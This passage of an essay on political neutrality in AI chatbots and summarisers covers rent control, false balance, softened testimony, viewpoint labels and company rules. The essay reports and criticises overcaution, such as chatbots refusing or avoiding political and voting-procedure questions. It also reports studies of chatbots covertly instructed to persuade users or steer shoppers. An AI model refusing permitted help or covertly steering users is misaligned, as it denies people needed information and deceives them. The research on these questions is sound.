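These ratings are the researchers' judgements, supported by arguments rather than measurements, and some are open to question. Refusal gets ticks for safety and fairness, even though the researchers warn that it can keep people from learning their rights and can favour the stronger side. Both ticks make sense if bad answers are the only danger, but people can also be harmed when they don't get the help they need.

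Uniform neutrality's tick for fairness is also doubtful. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that a system can treat all its users alike and still give them all slanted answers.

### Should Boston bring back rent control?

The four techniques for single answers are easier to compare on a real dispute. Massachusetts voters abolished rent control in 1994. Campaigners sought a vote in November 2026 to bring it back, with a 5% cap on annual rent increases. Axios' *Massachusetts high court rejects rent control ballot question* (2026) reports that the state's top court took the question off the ballot because its wording violated the state constitution. The National Apartment Association's *Rent Control Initiative Struck Down in Massachusetts* quotes an opponent who expects another attempt in 2028. Suppose a Boston resident asks a chatbot whether the city should bring rent control back.

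A refusal might read, "I can't take a position on political questions." The resident learns nothing about the dispute, including facts that neither side would deny, such as the court's decision. Refusals can also make a system biased. If the chatbot wrote arguments against rent control but refused to write any for it, the system would favour landlords even though each refusal looked neutral.

An avoidant answer might be, "Massachusetts voters ended rent control in a 1994 statewide ballot." This is true and relevant, but it doesn't answer the question, and it suggests that the public has already rejected the idea. The chatbot could add that Boston's own voters had supported keeping rent control by a wide margin, according to a council resolution published by the City of Boston. The answer would then seem to favour bringing it back. In a similar example from Fisher and colleagues, a chatbot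 avoids a question about how much to spend on schools by reporting their current share of the budget. Some readers will take that figure as a recommendation.

Reasonable pluralism requires a longer reply: "Supporters say a cap would ease the housing crisis and keep people from leaving the state. They point out that more than 27% of renters spend over half their income on housing. Opponents say investors would put their money elsewhere, so developers would build fewer homes and housing would become less affordable."

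This is much more informative, and it draws on what both campaigns have argued. CBS News' *Rent control in Massachusetts?* (2025) reported the supporters' hopes, and the 27% figure comes from the Boston resolution. Ballotpedia's *Massachusetts Rent Control Initiative (2026)* quotes the warning about investors from the head of a property developers' association. But the answer takes longer to read and still omits some positions, such as that the city should build homes itself. The resident also doesn't learn from it that the opponents it relies on have money at stake, or whose predictions are more likely to come true.

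With output transparency, the resident gets a recommendation and the priority behind it: "Yes, Boston should cap rent increases, because tenants can't wait years for developers to build new homes. This answer puts the security of current tenants ahead of the effect on future building, and someone with other priorities could reasonably disagree."

The drawback is that a person may adopt the recommendation anyway. Fisher and colleagues cite research in which biased models influenced people's political decisions even when they knew about the bias. A label can also put readers off a good argument. In *There's another reason the L.A. Times' AI-generated opinion ratings are bad*, Benton (2025) argues that placing opinion articles on a political scale makes them less persuasive because it makes changing one's mind harder. A conservative tenant might give the case for rent control a fair hearing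 if it weren't labelled left-wing.

Fisher and colleagues suggest that developers could choose a technique by working through a fixed series of questions. The resident is asking for an opinion, hasn't told the chatbot which side to take, and has raised a dispute with a few common positions that a short answer can cover, so the questions lead to reasonable pluralism. "Argue for rent control" would lead to output transparency instead, because the user has chosen the side. "Who is the best president?" has too many possible answers to cover, so they recommend avoidance or partial information.

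A fixed chart is easy to inspect, but someone has to answer the questions in it. One is whether the user has raised a topic with contested facts, and Fisher and colleagues admit that people could answer this differently for "Is climate change caused by human activity?" If a developer treats every loud disagreement as one between reasonable views, the chatbot will start to misreport the evidence.

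### Accuracy, when the evidence is unequal

False balance means presenting views as equally supported when the evidence for them is unequal. An answer can have this fault even if every sentence in it is true. "Some scientists say the climate is warming because of human activity, and others disagree" is correct, but it doesn't tell readers how few disagree.

Fisher and colleagues found a possible example when they asked models about the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They thought a plain answer was appropriate because they saw little serious debate about these rights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead gave several viewpoints in 69% of cases and avoided the question in another 17%. DeepSeek's R1 gave several viewpoints in 77% of cases, and GPT-4o in 35%.

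These models are now old, and the figures are rough because GPT-4o classified the answers and a human check on a small sample found only 75% agreement. Some of the answers may have been reasonable, since people who support free speech still disagree about its limits. But the Declaration also prohibits slavery, and a chatbot that set out two sides on that would present a settled question as disputed.

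In March 2025, the Los Angeles Times launched Insights, an AI tool that added opposing views to opinion articles. One of these was a column by Gustavo Arellano, who argued that Anaheim should not forget the Ku Klux Klan's part in its history. According to TheWrap's *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying KKK*, the tool added that local accounts sometimes present the 1920s Klan as a product of "white Protestant culture" and not "an explicitly hate-driven movement", "minimizing its ideological threat". Reilly called the notes "pro-KKK arguments" in *The LA Times’ new AI tool sympathized with the KKK*. The newspaper removed them the day after the launch.

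Many reports left out the end of the sentence, which criticises those local accounts for playing down the threat. Arellano thought the AI "actually got that right", because people in the area had been minimising the Klan since the 1920s. TheWrap's *The LA Times Has ‘Moved On’ From AI-Driven Bias Meter* reports that the managing editor, Hector Becerra, also denied that the note defended the Klan and blamed the misunderstanding on its passive, almost "backwards" wording.

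The note's position probably made the misunderstanding worse. The note supported Arellano's argument but appeared under the heading "different views on the topic", where readers would expect disagreement. Another note was closer to a counterargument, reporting critics' view that attention to the Klan distracts from Anaheim's identity as a diverse city. UTS (2025) adds that Arellano found the tool's other two notes "wildly out of context". No editor had checked any of the notes before publication.

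The case is therefore weak evidence that the model sympathised with racists, and better evidence about the tool's design. A program that has to attach different views to every opinion article will do so even when there is no good opposing case, and when there is one, it may present a weak version of it. Reilly reports that Insights labelled a right-leaning article about Trump's response to the Los Angeles wildfires as centrist. The opposing view it supplied did not mention Trump's threat to withhold federal aid from the city.

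AI systems can avoid false balance. In tests NPR ran with NewsGuard in 2026, popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories that China, Iran and Russia spread, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. A developer who wants even-handed answers on values can still train a model to reject false claims.

### Testimony in administrative language

People often describe injustice in angry or accusing words. A summariser that aims for a calm, balanced tone may keep what a complaint is about but leave out the accusation.

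Sylwia Frankowska-Takhari, an accessibility specialist at the publisher Springer Nature, noticed this in an informal trial of Microsoft's Copilot. The material came from two published studies of disabled academics, and the request was only to summarise the key themes. The result was clear and well organised, but its language was much milder than the speakers' own:

| What the person said | Matching line in the summary |
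|---|---|
| "I was kicked out of my doctoral program", after a diagnosis of schizophrenia | "identity disruption and emotional strain" |
| "It's very much you're on your own" | "administrative barriers and the burden of self-advocacy" |
| Academia "presumes that you're able to put in a 60-hour week" | "cultural norms of overwork and inflexibility" |

Frankowska-Takhari calls this "moral compression" and sees no factual error in the summary. That seems generous in the first case, because the summary replaces the speaker's account of what a university did with a description of how the speaker felt. Someone who read only the summary would not learn that the university had removed a student from a course, and so could not ask whether it should have.

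Frankowska-Takhari presents the trial as exploratory, and it used only one tool and a few excerpts. A request for themes also tends to produce general language, and a human assistant given the same request might have written something similar. However, the problem probably isn't limited to Copilot. In a study by Subbiah and colleagues, psychologists read AI summaries of life stories from a different kind of interview and found that the models played down painful events.

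Searching for common themes can also hide rare but serious events. Suppose 30 of 40 disabled academics complain about paperwork and one describes an expulsion. A summary that ranks complaints by frequency will put paperwork first and may omit the expulsion. Frankowska-Takhari warns that such summaries could make injustice easier for institutions to absorb. A university that reads only about "administrative barriers" may redesign its forms and never have to review the expulsion.

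A summariser can stay neutral between the student and the university without this softening. It could write, "One researcher reported being 'kicked out' of a doctoral programme after a diagnosis of schizophrenia." This attributes the claim to the researcher and takes no position on whether the university acted properly. The university might prefer the milder version, but only because that version favours it. The main drawback of the attributed version is that it takes more space, and a short summary can't quote everyone.

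### Usefulness, when the reader wanted a judgement

Some people ask an AI system for help because they can't judge a matter themselves. Suppose a tenant asks whether it is normal for a lease to let the landlord enter without notice. The answer "Landlords and tenants take different views of entry clauses" favours nobody, but it doesn't help the tenant decide whether to sign. If such clauses are rare, the system should make that clear, even though the information favours tenants.

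A developer's caution about politics can also lead a model to avoid questions with simple answers. Fisher and colleagues put 44 questions from official American voting websites to several models. GPT-4o answered 39 directly, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, also an older model, refused or avoided ten. A chatbot that won't explain how to register to vote makes voting harder for the people who rely on it, without protecting anyone from political influence.

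Treating everyone alike involves a similar loss. A voter might describe their opinions on housing and taxes and ask which candidate comes closest. Under strict uniform neutrality, the system would have to ignore those opinions and give everyone the same reply, so it couldn't answer the question. It could answer and still be neutral in a weaker sense if it used the same method to compare each voter's opinions with the candidates' positions.

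The loss is greatest when a question depends on values, because the system can't make a recommendation without choosing some. It can at least explain what would follow from different priorities. The Boston resident might learn that people who care most about current tenants tend to support a cap, while those who care most about new building tend to oppose one. The resident would then know what the choice involved but would still have to make it, which is harder than following a recommendation.

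### Variety, when every summary moves to the centre

Kennedy and colleagues found signs that models make partisan articles sound more centrist, though errors by the AI judge could explain many of their results. If summarisers do this, the harm goes beyond any single summary.

Suppose five columns about rent control score −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where −1 is strongly in favour and 1 is strongly against. A summariser moves each halfway to the centre, so the summaries score −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.5. The average is 0 before and after, so a test of average slant would not detect the change. But the distance between the strongest supporter and the strongest opponent has halved, and a reader who relies on the summaries will think the two sides are closer to agreement than they are. The reader may also miss the best arguments, if the columnists with the strongest views made them.

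Neutrality through diversity is meant to prevent this kind of sameness. Fisher and colleagues trace it to the "marketplace of ideas", in which the best ideas win through competition, and to the traditional press, where readers could compare newspapers with different slants. Their definition requires the variance of the systems' answers, which is the average squared distance from the mean, to exceed a chosen threshold. Three chatbots that score −1, 0 and 1 on rent control have a variance of about 0.67, while scores of −0.1, 0 and 0.1 give less than 0.01.

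High variance doesn't guarantee a good range of views. Two chatbots at −1 and two at 1 have a variance of 1, higher than the first group's, but none would represent a moderate. People would also have to know how the systems differ and be willing to use more than one. Fisher and colleagues add that contradictory answers may confuse users, and that a more open market could let in unsafe systems that spread misinformation. In early 2025 they thought a suitably varied market did not yet exist, because most models had a liberal slant.

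### What readers get in return

Defenders of neutrality can accept all these losses and still think neutrality is justified. Stray expects AI systems to become the main way people learn about politics, by summarising news that people once read for themselves. A slanted newspaper competes with other newspapers, but a popular chatbot may answer people on every side of a dispute, and they don't see one another's answers.

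Suppose half of Eastmere's 12,000 adults ask the same chatbot about a local referendum, and its slant changes one in fifty of their votes. That moves 120 votes in the same direction. If those 6,000 people talked to their neighbours instead, just as many votes might change, but many of the changes would cancel out.

Stanford HAI argues that politically biased systems may keep people from forming independent opinions, which liberal democracies rely on. Fisher and colleagues add that neutrality respects people's right to decide for themselves, and that developers often can't know which view is best. These are good reasons for a system not to press one view on all its users. They also count against reflective neutrality, because a chatbot that repeats people's opinions back to them does little to help them test those opinions.

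Neutrality also helps a shared service keep its users' trust. If Eastmere council's chatbot argued for closing the shelter, opponents of the closure might stop believing what it told them about school places or bin collections. Readers may not give up much in return for a neutral service. In the study by Stray and colleagues, people approved of the most successful balanced answers almost as much as they did of answers that argued only for their own side.

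The argument from independence supports some of the sacrifices better than others. It gives a chatbot a reason to withhold its verdict on rent control, because residents can reach their own if they have the arguments and the facts. But it doesn't support softening an accusation or hiding that the evidence favours one side, since readers need that information to judge for themselves.

### A ballot guide, a medical record and a literary essay

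The case for withholding judgement is strongest for a ballot guide, because all the voters receive it, they disagree about the question, and the result binds everyone. A guide to a rent-control vote should therefore make no recommendation, even though some voters would like one. It should use the same wording for every voter, explain what the law would change, give each campaign's main arguments, and identify interested parties, such as landlords' associations and tenants' groups. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes a warning in Politico magazine that voters are getting "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries". A guide that repeated both campaigns' claims without checking them would still be passing on partisan talking points, so it should correct any claim that is plainly false.

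Refusing to answer is a poor choice for a ballot guide, because the voter still has to vote and will probably rely on whichever campaign spent more on advertising.

The next doctor to read a medical record needs both judgement and detail from it. Suppose a patient says, "I told them twice the pain was unbearable, and they sent me home." An AI system that records "Patient expressed concerns about previous care" leaves out how bad the pain was, that she reported it twice, and how the hospital responded. The system could include all of this without judging whether the hospital made a mistake by writing "Patient reports telling the hospital twice that her pain was unbearable and being sent home."

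The record should also state clearly which illness the doctor thinks most likely. If it gave an unlikely diagnosis equal space, a colleague might order the wrong test first. Neutrality between men and women is still essential, so the record should describe the same symptoms as equally serious in both. Rickman's comparison of care notes tested for this, and a hospital can achieve it without giving up accuracy or detail.

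Neutrality is least useful in a literary essay. Someone who reads an essay on "The Road Not Taken" usually wants a critic's interpretation, not a list of everything the poem might mean. If a user asks an AI system for an essay arguing that the traveller is fooling himself, the system should make that argument as well as it can. It must still quote the poem correctly and address the lines that seem to contradict the argument. Readers who disagree lose little, because they can easily find or request another essay. But if an examination board gave every student in the country the same AI-written guide to the poem, students would have good reason to expect more than one interpretation, since many would never read another account of it.

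## Declared viewpoints and multiple readings as an alternative

An examination board could address those students' complaint by naming the critic whose reading its guide to "The Road Not Taken" follows. It could also print two readings that disagree. Neither guide would be neutral, but students would know they were reading an interpretation. Some researchers want AI systems to work similarly. Designers would choose a summary's point of view instead of trying to remove it, tell readers what it is, and make other points of view easy to find.

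### Why a stated position is easier to check

The idea owes much to feminist philosophy of science. In *Situated Knowledges*, Haraway (1988) wanted to admit that all knowledge comes from a particular position and still aim for faithful accounts of a real world. She rejected the view that scientists see the world as it is, from no particular position, which she called the "god trick". She also rejected the view that every scientific claim is just a move in a struggle for power.

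One of Haraway's examples is a National Geographic anniversary book with colour-enhanced pictures of the outer planets. The pictures were reassembled from digital signals, but the book presented them as though readers were seeing the planets directly. A caption explaining how the pictures were made would stop readers from assuming that an astronaut would see the same colours, and it would not make the pictures less accurate.

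Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, explains that a colleague who repeats a scientist's work may notice that scientist's prejudice, but repeating the work won't reveal a prejudice that nearly all scientists in the field share. She therefore considers the ordinary idea of objectivity too weak, whereas other critics had called it too rigorous. Her "strong objectivity" also requires researchers to examine their own position in relation to what they study.

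Harding advises starting from the lives of people who have little power, because doing so raises questions that others miss. The sociologist Dorothy Smith, for example, pointed out that women did most of the work of caring for bodies and homes, which freed men in the ruling groups for abstract work. To those men, caring looked like part of nature. Anyone who starts from the women's lives will ask why society gives them this work. Harding doesn't claim that this starting point guarantees the right answer, or that the answer will lie in those women's lives.

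In Eastmere, the reporter, the councillors and the software's developers probably all have homes. They could check one another's summaries of the vote to close the Dock Street shelter without ever asking where people will sleep in April, which someone who sleeps at the shelter would ask straight away.

People can sometimes find an undeclared position too. Rickman found that Google's Gemma described men's and women's needs differently, which nobody had disclosed. But finding this took hundreds of paired care notes and a standard based on how the summaries were used. A stated purpose can supply a standard where the request "Summarise this" doesn't. If a summary is labelled as being for people who use the shelter, leaving out the hotel's opening date is plainly a fault. Without the label, the council could defend the omission as a reasonable choice. The label doesn't make the summary true, though,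 and may itself be vague or false.

### The layers behind a council summariser

A label also has to describe the right thing. Murray-Rust and colleagues distinguish between the position a system's makers hold, the one they intend the system to take, and the one it takes in use. They trace all three through layers, from the world's texts to the conversation with a user. Their scheme might apply as follows to the summariser on Eastmere council's website, which wrote Summary A, the version that mentions the failed fire inspections and the hotel rooms.

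| Layer | Makers | What they intend | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Web authors, and the developer's staff who select their writing | A broad sample of public writing | Knows the language of council announcements better than that of shelter users |
| Later training | Raters and the developer's safety staff | Helpful, polite answers | Makes residents' angry speeches sound calm |
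| System prompt | Council staff | Residents learn what the council is doing to help | Mentions the hotel but not its opening date |
| Search and page design | The council's web team | Reliable sources and a familiar layout | Relies on press releases and looks like an official record |
| Conversation | A resident | To find out where people will sleep in April | Gives the June date only after a second question |

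The columns can differ even when everyone is honest, as with the filters that wrongly flag African American English as abuse. Murray-Rust and colleagues report that the filter for C4, a large collection of web text, also removed writing about LGBTQ people, although its makers meant to remove only harmful content. A label that listed only their intention would have left out this effect.

Publishing a system prompt reveals one of the five layers. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite research in which the framing of the conversation explained about 90% of the variation in models' answers to a political questionnaire. They also describe "ruptures", in which a lower layer shows through a higher one. For instance, a model may keep some of its own views when a user asks it to play a character with different ones.

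They find that AI companies usually present their systems as neutral, while outside auditors supply most of the evidence about what the systems do. Organisations that build products on these models seldom describe the overall viewpoint of the resulting product. Eastmere council could do so only by reading a large number of its summaries. Its staff know what they told the software to do, but they did not choose its training text.

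### A view from somewhere or from everywhere

A model trained on many authors may seem to have no single position to declare. *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) compares the "view from everywhere" that such a model might offer with Rawls's "original position", a thought experiment in which people choose the principles of their society without knowing their own class, race, sex or talents. Rawls sought impartiality by removing identity, whereas a model might approach it by combining representations of many identities, since it has no wealth, family or nationality of its own to protect.

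Neuman offers this as a hypothesis to test. An answer that sounds impartial could come from real impartiality, or it could be a rough average of the training text, the outlook of educated English-speaking institutions, or a habit of inclusive language that later training rewarded. To tell these apart, researchers could describe invented groups, such as the Orins, Belans and Taves, each with a size, an income and a level of health. If a model's decisions changed only when familiar labels such as "Black" or "Christian" replaced the invented names, the model would be responding to the labels rather than the groups' circumstances.

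Murray-Rust and colleagues, who object that particular people's choices have shaped any such view, call it "a *somewhere* that has forgotten its address".

Neuman accepts much of this. Wealthy and well-connected people produce more of the text that survives, and outsiders write many of the descriptions of marginalised groups, so training on it all is nothing like counting "twenty trillion equally weighted votes". Developers could give some voices more weight, but they would have to choose whether to weight them by population, vulnerability, expertise or past exclusion, and Neuman says there is no neutral answer.

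Knowing every position would not be enough to decide what to do either. Suppose one plan for a neighbourhood of 100 people gives 90 of them 10 units of benefit each and the other 10 nothing, while another gives everyone 8 units. The averages are 9 and 8. The economist John Harsanyi argued that someone with an equal chance of being any of the 100 should choose the higher average, which favours the first plan. Rawls gave priority to the people who are worst off, which favours the second. Even a model that described all 100 lives perfectly could not recommend a plan without one of these rules or another.

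The view from everywhere is more useful as a way to find missing perspectives. A model could list objections to the closure that Eastmere's councillors had not considered, but it could not speak for the people who raised those objections. Neuman calls it "technocratic ventriloquism" when a government asks a model what a community thinks instead of asking the community.

### Designs that show their point of view

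The simplest design is a label. An advice centre in Eastmere might put this above its summary of the vote: "For people who use the Dock Street shelter. Covers closing dates, beds and other places to stay. Leaves out repair costs and the council debate. Eastmere Advice Centre wrote the instructions. Tell us if something is missing." The label states the purpose, the main omissions and who can correct them, so readers learn more from it than from "AI summaries may contain mistakes".

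Another design shows several readings side by side. Suppose the council's website showed Summary A next to Summary B, which mentioned the 5–4 vote, the nearly full beds and the 14 miles to the next shelter. A reader would see that people could tell the story in different ways, and would get five of the newspaper report's eight facts.

But neither summary says that the shelter closes at the end of March or that the hotel opens in June, so even readers who compared the summaries carefully couldn't work out that neither building would be open for two months. This is a small example of Harding's problem of shared assumptions, because comparing readings shows where they disagree but can hide what they all overlook. For a short source, software could list the facts that none of the readings uses. Someone also has to decide which readings to show, because few people will read more than two or three.

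Some groups have started with the training text. Murray-Rust and colleagues describe language models from Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation. Under Te Hiku's licence, the community governs the collected Māori text as *taonga*, or treasure. The makers of GPT-NL and EuroLLM chose their training data to reflect a European viewpoint. These projects can change what a model learns, which labelling a finished product cannot do. A community's own model may still favour some members over others, as any collection of texts can.

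Doing AI Differently is a more general programme, led by the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Edinburgh and the UK's Arts and Humanities Research Council. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Why cultural complexity need to be built into AI design* describes the programme's proposal for "interpretive technologies", systems built from the start to handle ambiguity, context and several perspectives. The programme also calls for a wider range of AI architectures, and for systems in which people and software work together. Drew Hemment, one of its leaders, argues that current AI often fails when nuance and context matter most. The announcement sets out aims and a plan to fund research, but does not present a working summariser.

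Kommers, Hemment and colleagues propose three principles for evaluating such systems, based on their view that interpretation is plural, ambiguous and dependent on context. They say tests should continue over several exchanges, involve people as well as machines, and measure the cultural setting as well as the model's output. They cite existing work that does some of this. In one study, certain social behaviours, such as building a relationship with the user, appeared only after several turns of conversation. Another test, of cultural expectations, drew on more than 10,000 human judgements.

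In a test of the Dock Street summariser along these lines, people who use the shelter and people who live next to it might question the system for ten minutes. Researchers would then find out what each group had learned and what it still needed to know. The result would be closer to a report than a score, so it would be harder to use for ranking models. Kommers and colleagues offer their principles as a proposal and report no trials with users.

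### An open argument and eight weeks of hidden ones

The case for declared viewpoints assumes that people deal better with a slant they know about. An experiment from November 2026 did not test this assumption, though it seems related. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks, and some of them then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly challenged their view.

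Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, these effects would equal about 1 and 21 percentage points, though the 1-point effect could be due to chance.

The tenfold difference in persuasion cannot be attributed to declaring the viewpoint alone, because the two groups also received very different amounts of argument. Although the researchers tried to create openings, 40% of people in the hidden group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. When the chatbot did raise it, the sentences that named it typically totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Velez and colleagues estimate that the hidden arguments moved those who received them by 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

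"Open" also meant only that the chatbot argued directly; participants did not see its instructions. They rated it as far more intended to persuade, and more biased, than a chatbot that talked about autumn, yet it still changed many of their minds. So recognising an attempt to persuade is not enough to cancel its effect.

The experiment also does not show that a hidden slant in a summariser would be harmless. The chatbot could mention basic income only when the conversation gave it an opening, and it did so in only about 3.4% of conversations. A summariser does not need an opening, because the user has already asked about the subject.

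A smaller test in the same study comes closer to this situation. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either gave a balanced account or was instructed to present social media more positively. The positive version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the hidden arguments about basic income. Three weeks later, an effect of 0.101 remained. The comparison is rough because the topics differed, but it suggests that a slant matters more when people have come to learn about the topic.

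### What a label has to say

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) isolated the effect of disclosure by changing only what people knew about their conversation with a chatbot. Each of 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that promoted one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. It was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade. One group saw no label, another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and a third saw the same label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for.

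| What people saw | Average shift towards the policy, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| The label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The plain label made no meaningful difference, although almost 98% of the people who saw it remembered it. At least 98% of every group already knew they were talking to an AI, so people learned almost nothing new from the label. The instructions, which did contain new information, roughly halved the effect. People who saw the instructions argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative.

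This is good evidence for stating a system's purpose, and it counts against labels that mention only AI. The study measured how far people's views moved, not whether they judged the policies better, so they may have discounted good arguments along with bad ones. It also covered only one short conversation, and people who see the same notice every day may stop reading it.

A vaguer warning may have no effect. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, people wrote about social issues with software that suggested slanted ways to finish their sentences, and their attitudes moved in the same direction. The researchers tried warning people about the bias beforehand and telling them about it afterwards, but "nothing helped," one of them, Naaman, told Scientific American. Unlike Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants, these people were told that the software was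 biased but not shown exactly what it would argue for. Slanted suggestions may also be harder to resist because people adopt them as part of their own writing.

However, readers probably can't spot slant well enough to do without labels. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot steered shoppers towards sponsored products, and only 22% reported noticing any bias. When the chatbot was told to hide this steering, the figure fell to 15%.

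An honest label can also harm the organisation that uses it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people who saw the instructions thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. An organisation therefore has a reason to describe its purpose as mildly as it can. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

### When readers pick the side they already support

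If people can choose a viewpoint, many will choose their own, as the Americans in Zoizner and colleagues' experiment did with news outlets. The study by Stray and colleagues suggests they may not notice what that viewpoint leaves out.

One result makes this less worrying. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers instructed an AI system to either strengthen or weaken people's stated views on subjects such as housing and immigration. The conversations made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days, and the researchers found no sign that the system could strengthen beliefs. But people can be badly informed even if their confidence doesn't change. A resident who always asked for the case against closure might never learn that the building had failed its fire inspections.

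A designer could reduce this risk by showing an opposing reading on the same page, without waiting for the user to ask. Labels that make a system look partisan may make this less effective. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that people who had reason to think a model was politically biased were less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions. The effect was small, but defenders of multiple readings especially want to encourage this use of AI.

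### Who answers for the position

A columnist who declares a position can defend it, change it or lose readers over it. A model has no reputation of its own to lose. It can produce a defence of its summary on request, then an equally fluent apology, without being committed to either. Murray-Rust and colleagues accept this. They also ask whether it is right to apply an idea that feminist thinkers developed for people whom society wrongly ignored to corporate software. Their defence is that the idea can also expose the opposite problem, in which people believe a speaker too readily.

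This objection is decisive against a label that reads only "This AI takes the council's view". It is weaker if a named organisation accepts responsibility for the summary. The council can answer for its system prompt and web page, and can choose a different model, even though it can't explain every sentence the model writes.

The council would also have to check that the system's behaviour matches its label. Velez and colleagues gave their chatbot matching instructions to argue for or against basic income, depending on the participant, but it followed them unevenly, so a label copied from the instructions would have wrongly implied that it argued equally hard for both sides. People whose chatbot was meant to argue for the policy had an average of 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, compared with 1.8 for the others. The chatbot often argued for the policy directly, but when arguing against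 it, often began by conceding its benefits.

Eastmere's staff could make a similar comparison by reading 100 of their own summaries. If, according to the label, the summaries should cover the effects on people who use the shelter, but only a handful mentioned the two-month gap, residents could ask the council to correct either the software or the label.

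## Who decides what counts as neutral

If residents complain that Eastmere council's summaries are slanted, the council decides whether they are right, although it is a party to the dispute about the shelter. The company behind the software has its own rules about neutrality, and a national government may add more. Each can define neutrality differently.

### OpenAI's objective point of view

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's published rules for its models, says that a model must never steer a user "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". Steering includes selective emphasis, leaving out certain viewpoints and refusing to discuss controversial subjects. The rule mainly requires neutrality of aim, so it doesn't clearly cover a model that accidentally omits that the next shelter is 14 miles away.

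Another rule, "Assume an objective point of view", is closer to neutrality of procedure. On factual questions, the model should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions such as euthanasia, it should describe the laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. When describing several views, it should give each attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support".

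That resembles Wikipedia's policy, except that Wikipedia's editors ignore how popular a view is with the general public. On a question of values, such as whether the shelter is worth the cost of repairs, the rule has to rely mostly on acceptance, but it doesn't specify whose. Most people in Eastmere might favour closing the shelter while most people in the country oppose it.

The rule also has an exception for questions such as whether slavery should be legal or genocide is justified. The model should clearly answer that both are wrong because they violate fundamental human rights. Few people will object to those examples, but many opponents of abortion believe it violates a right to life, and many supporters believe a ban violates a woman's rights over her own body. The people who decide which questions fall under the exception therefore decide when the model takes sides.

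OpenAI's sample replies involve similar judgements. When a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, the approved reply begins "Absolutely!" and calls the celebration a meaningful way to honour history. A reply that dwells on the country's unfinished work for marginalised people counts as a violation. OpenAI sensibly reads the question as a request for reassurance, but the approved reply still takes a view of the holiday.

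Users and developers (the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models) can override the objective point of view only by asking explicitly. Hints are enough to change weaker defaults, such as tone. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says that defaults such as objectivity "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". A user who complains about taxes may therefore get chattier replies, but should get one-sided replies only if they ask for them.

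On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, which do not include objectivity: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. A Japanese comparison of the old and new versions, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), shows that the heading "Seek the truth together", which had covered objectivity, was removed. Objectivity is still the default. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers can still ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear.

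This limit matters more now because, under the new version, models should also look beyond people's literal words and use memories of past conversations. A model that remembers a user's politics could easily start repeating them, which Fisher and colleagues call reflective neutrality. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new document similar to the old one in both philosophy and practice. That seems right about objectivity, since the 2025 version already required an explicit request.

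### Anthropic's professional reticence

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) relies more on acceptance. By default, Anthropic wants people of all political views to see its model Claude as fair and trustworthy, and to be right to do so. Surveying readers can't establish whether their trust is deserved. The constitution also requires factual accuracy on politically sensitive subjects, so a summary that called the failed fire inspections "disputed" would not be good enough, even if it pleased both sides.

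Claude should also use neutral terms where possible, make the best case for most viewpoints when asked, and represent several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". Someone has to judge whether such a consensus exists, just as someone at OpenAI has to judge what counts as a fundamental right.

The constitution says that Claude should generally not volunteer political opinions, and compares Claude to professionals who deal with the public. Another passage, quoted by Szczesny, calls this "professional reticence". A librarian may have firm views on abortion and still help every reader find books on it. OpenAI's 2025 document includes a different approach, in which a model asked about affirmative action may reply that it has no opinions on the subject. Both approaches avoid pressing a view on the user, but reticence does little to keep summaries neutral. A summary can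 be slanted without containing an opinion, as with Summary A, which mentioned the fire inspections and the hotel rooms.

Anthropic accepts that its broader ethical aims for Claude are "not fully neutral across different ethical and philosophical positions". Where full neutrality is impossible or undesirable, it aims for judgements that "wide swaths of relevant stakeholders can feel reasonably comfortable with". This is a weaker standard than the equal approval Stray and colleagues propose, because many people could be comfortable with a judgement that one small group finds intolerable.

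Both companies let the organisation that deploys a model change these defaults. In one of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the approved reply is "No", although OpenAI notes the user may not know about the instruction. Anthropic says Claude should generally accommodate such changes, within limits. Both would therefore probably accept Eastmere council's instruction to mention what the council is doing to help. OpenAI also says it will never intentionally use system messages to compromise objectivity in its own products, including ChatGPT, so a resident who asks ChatGPT directly has more protection than one who reads the council's website.

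### The American order on "woke AI"

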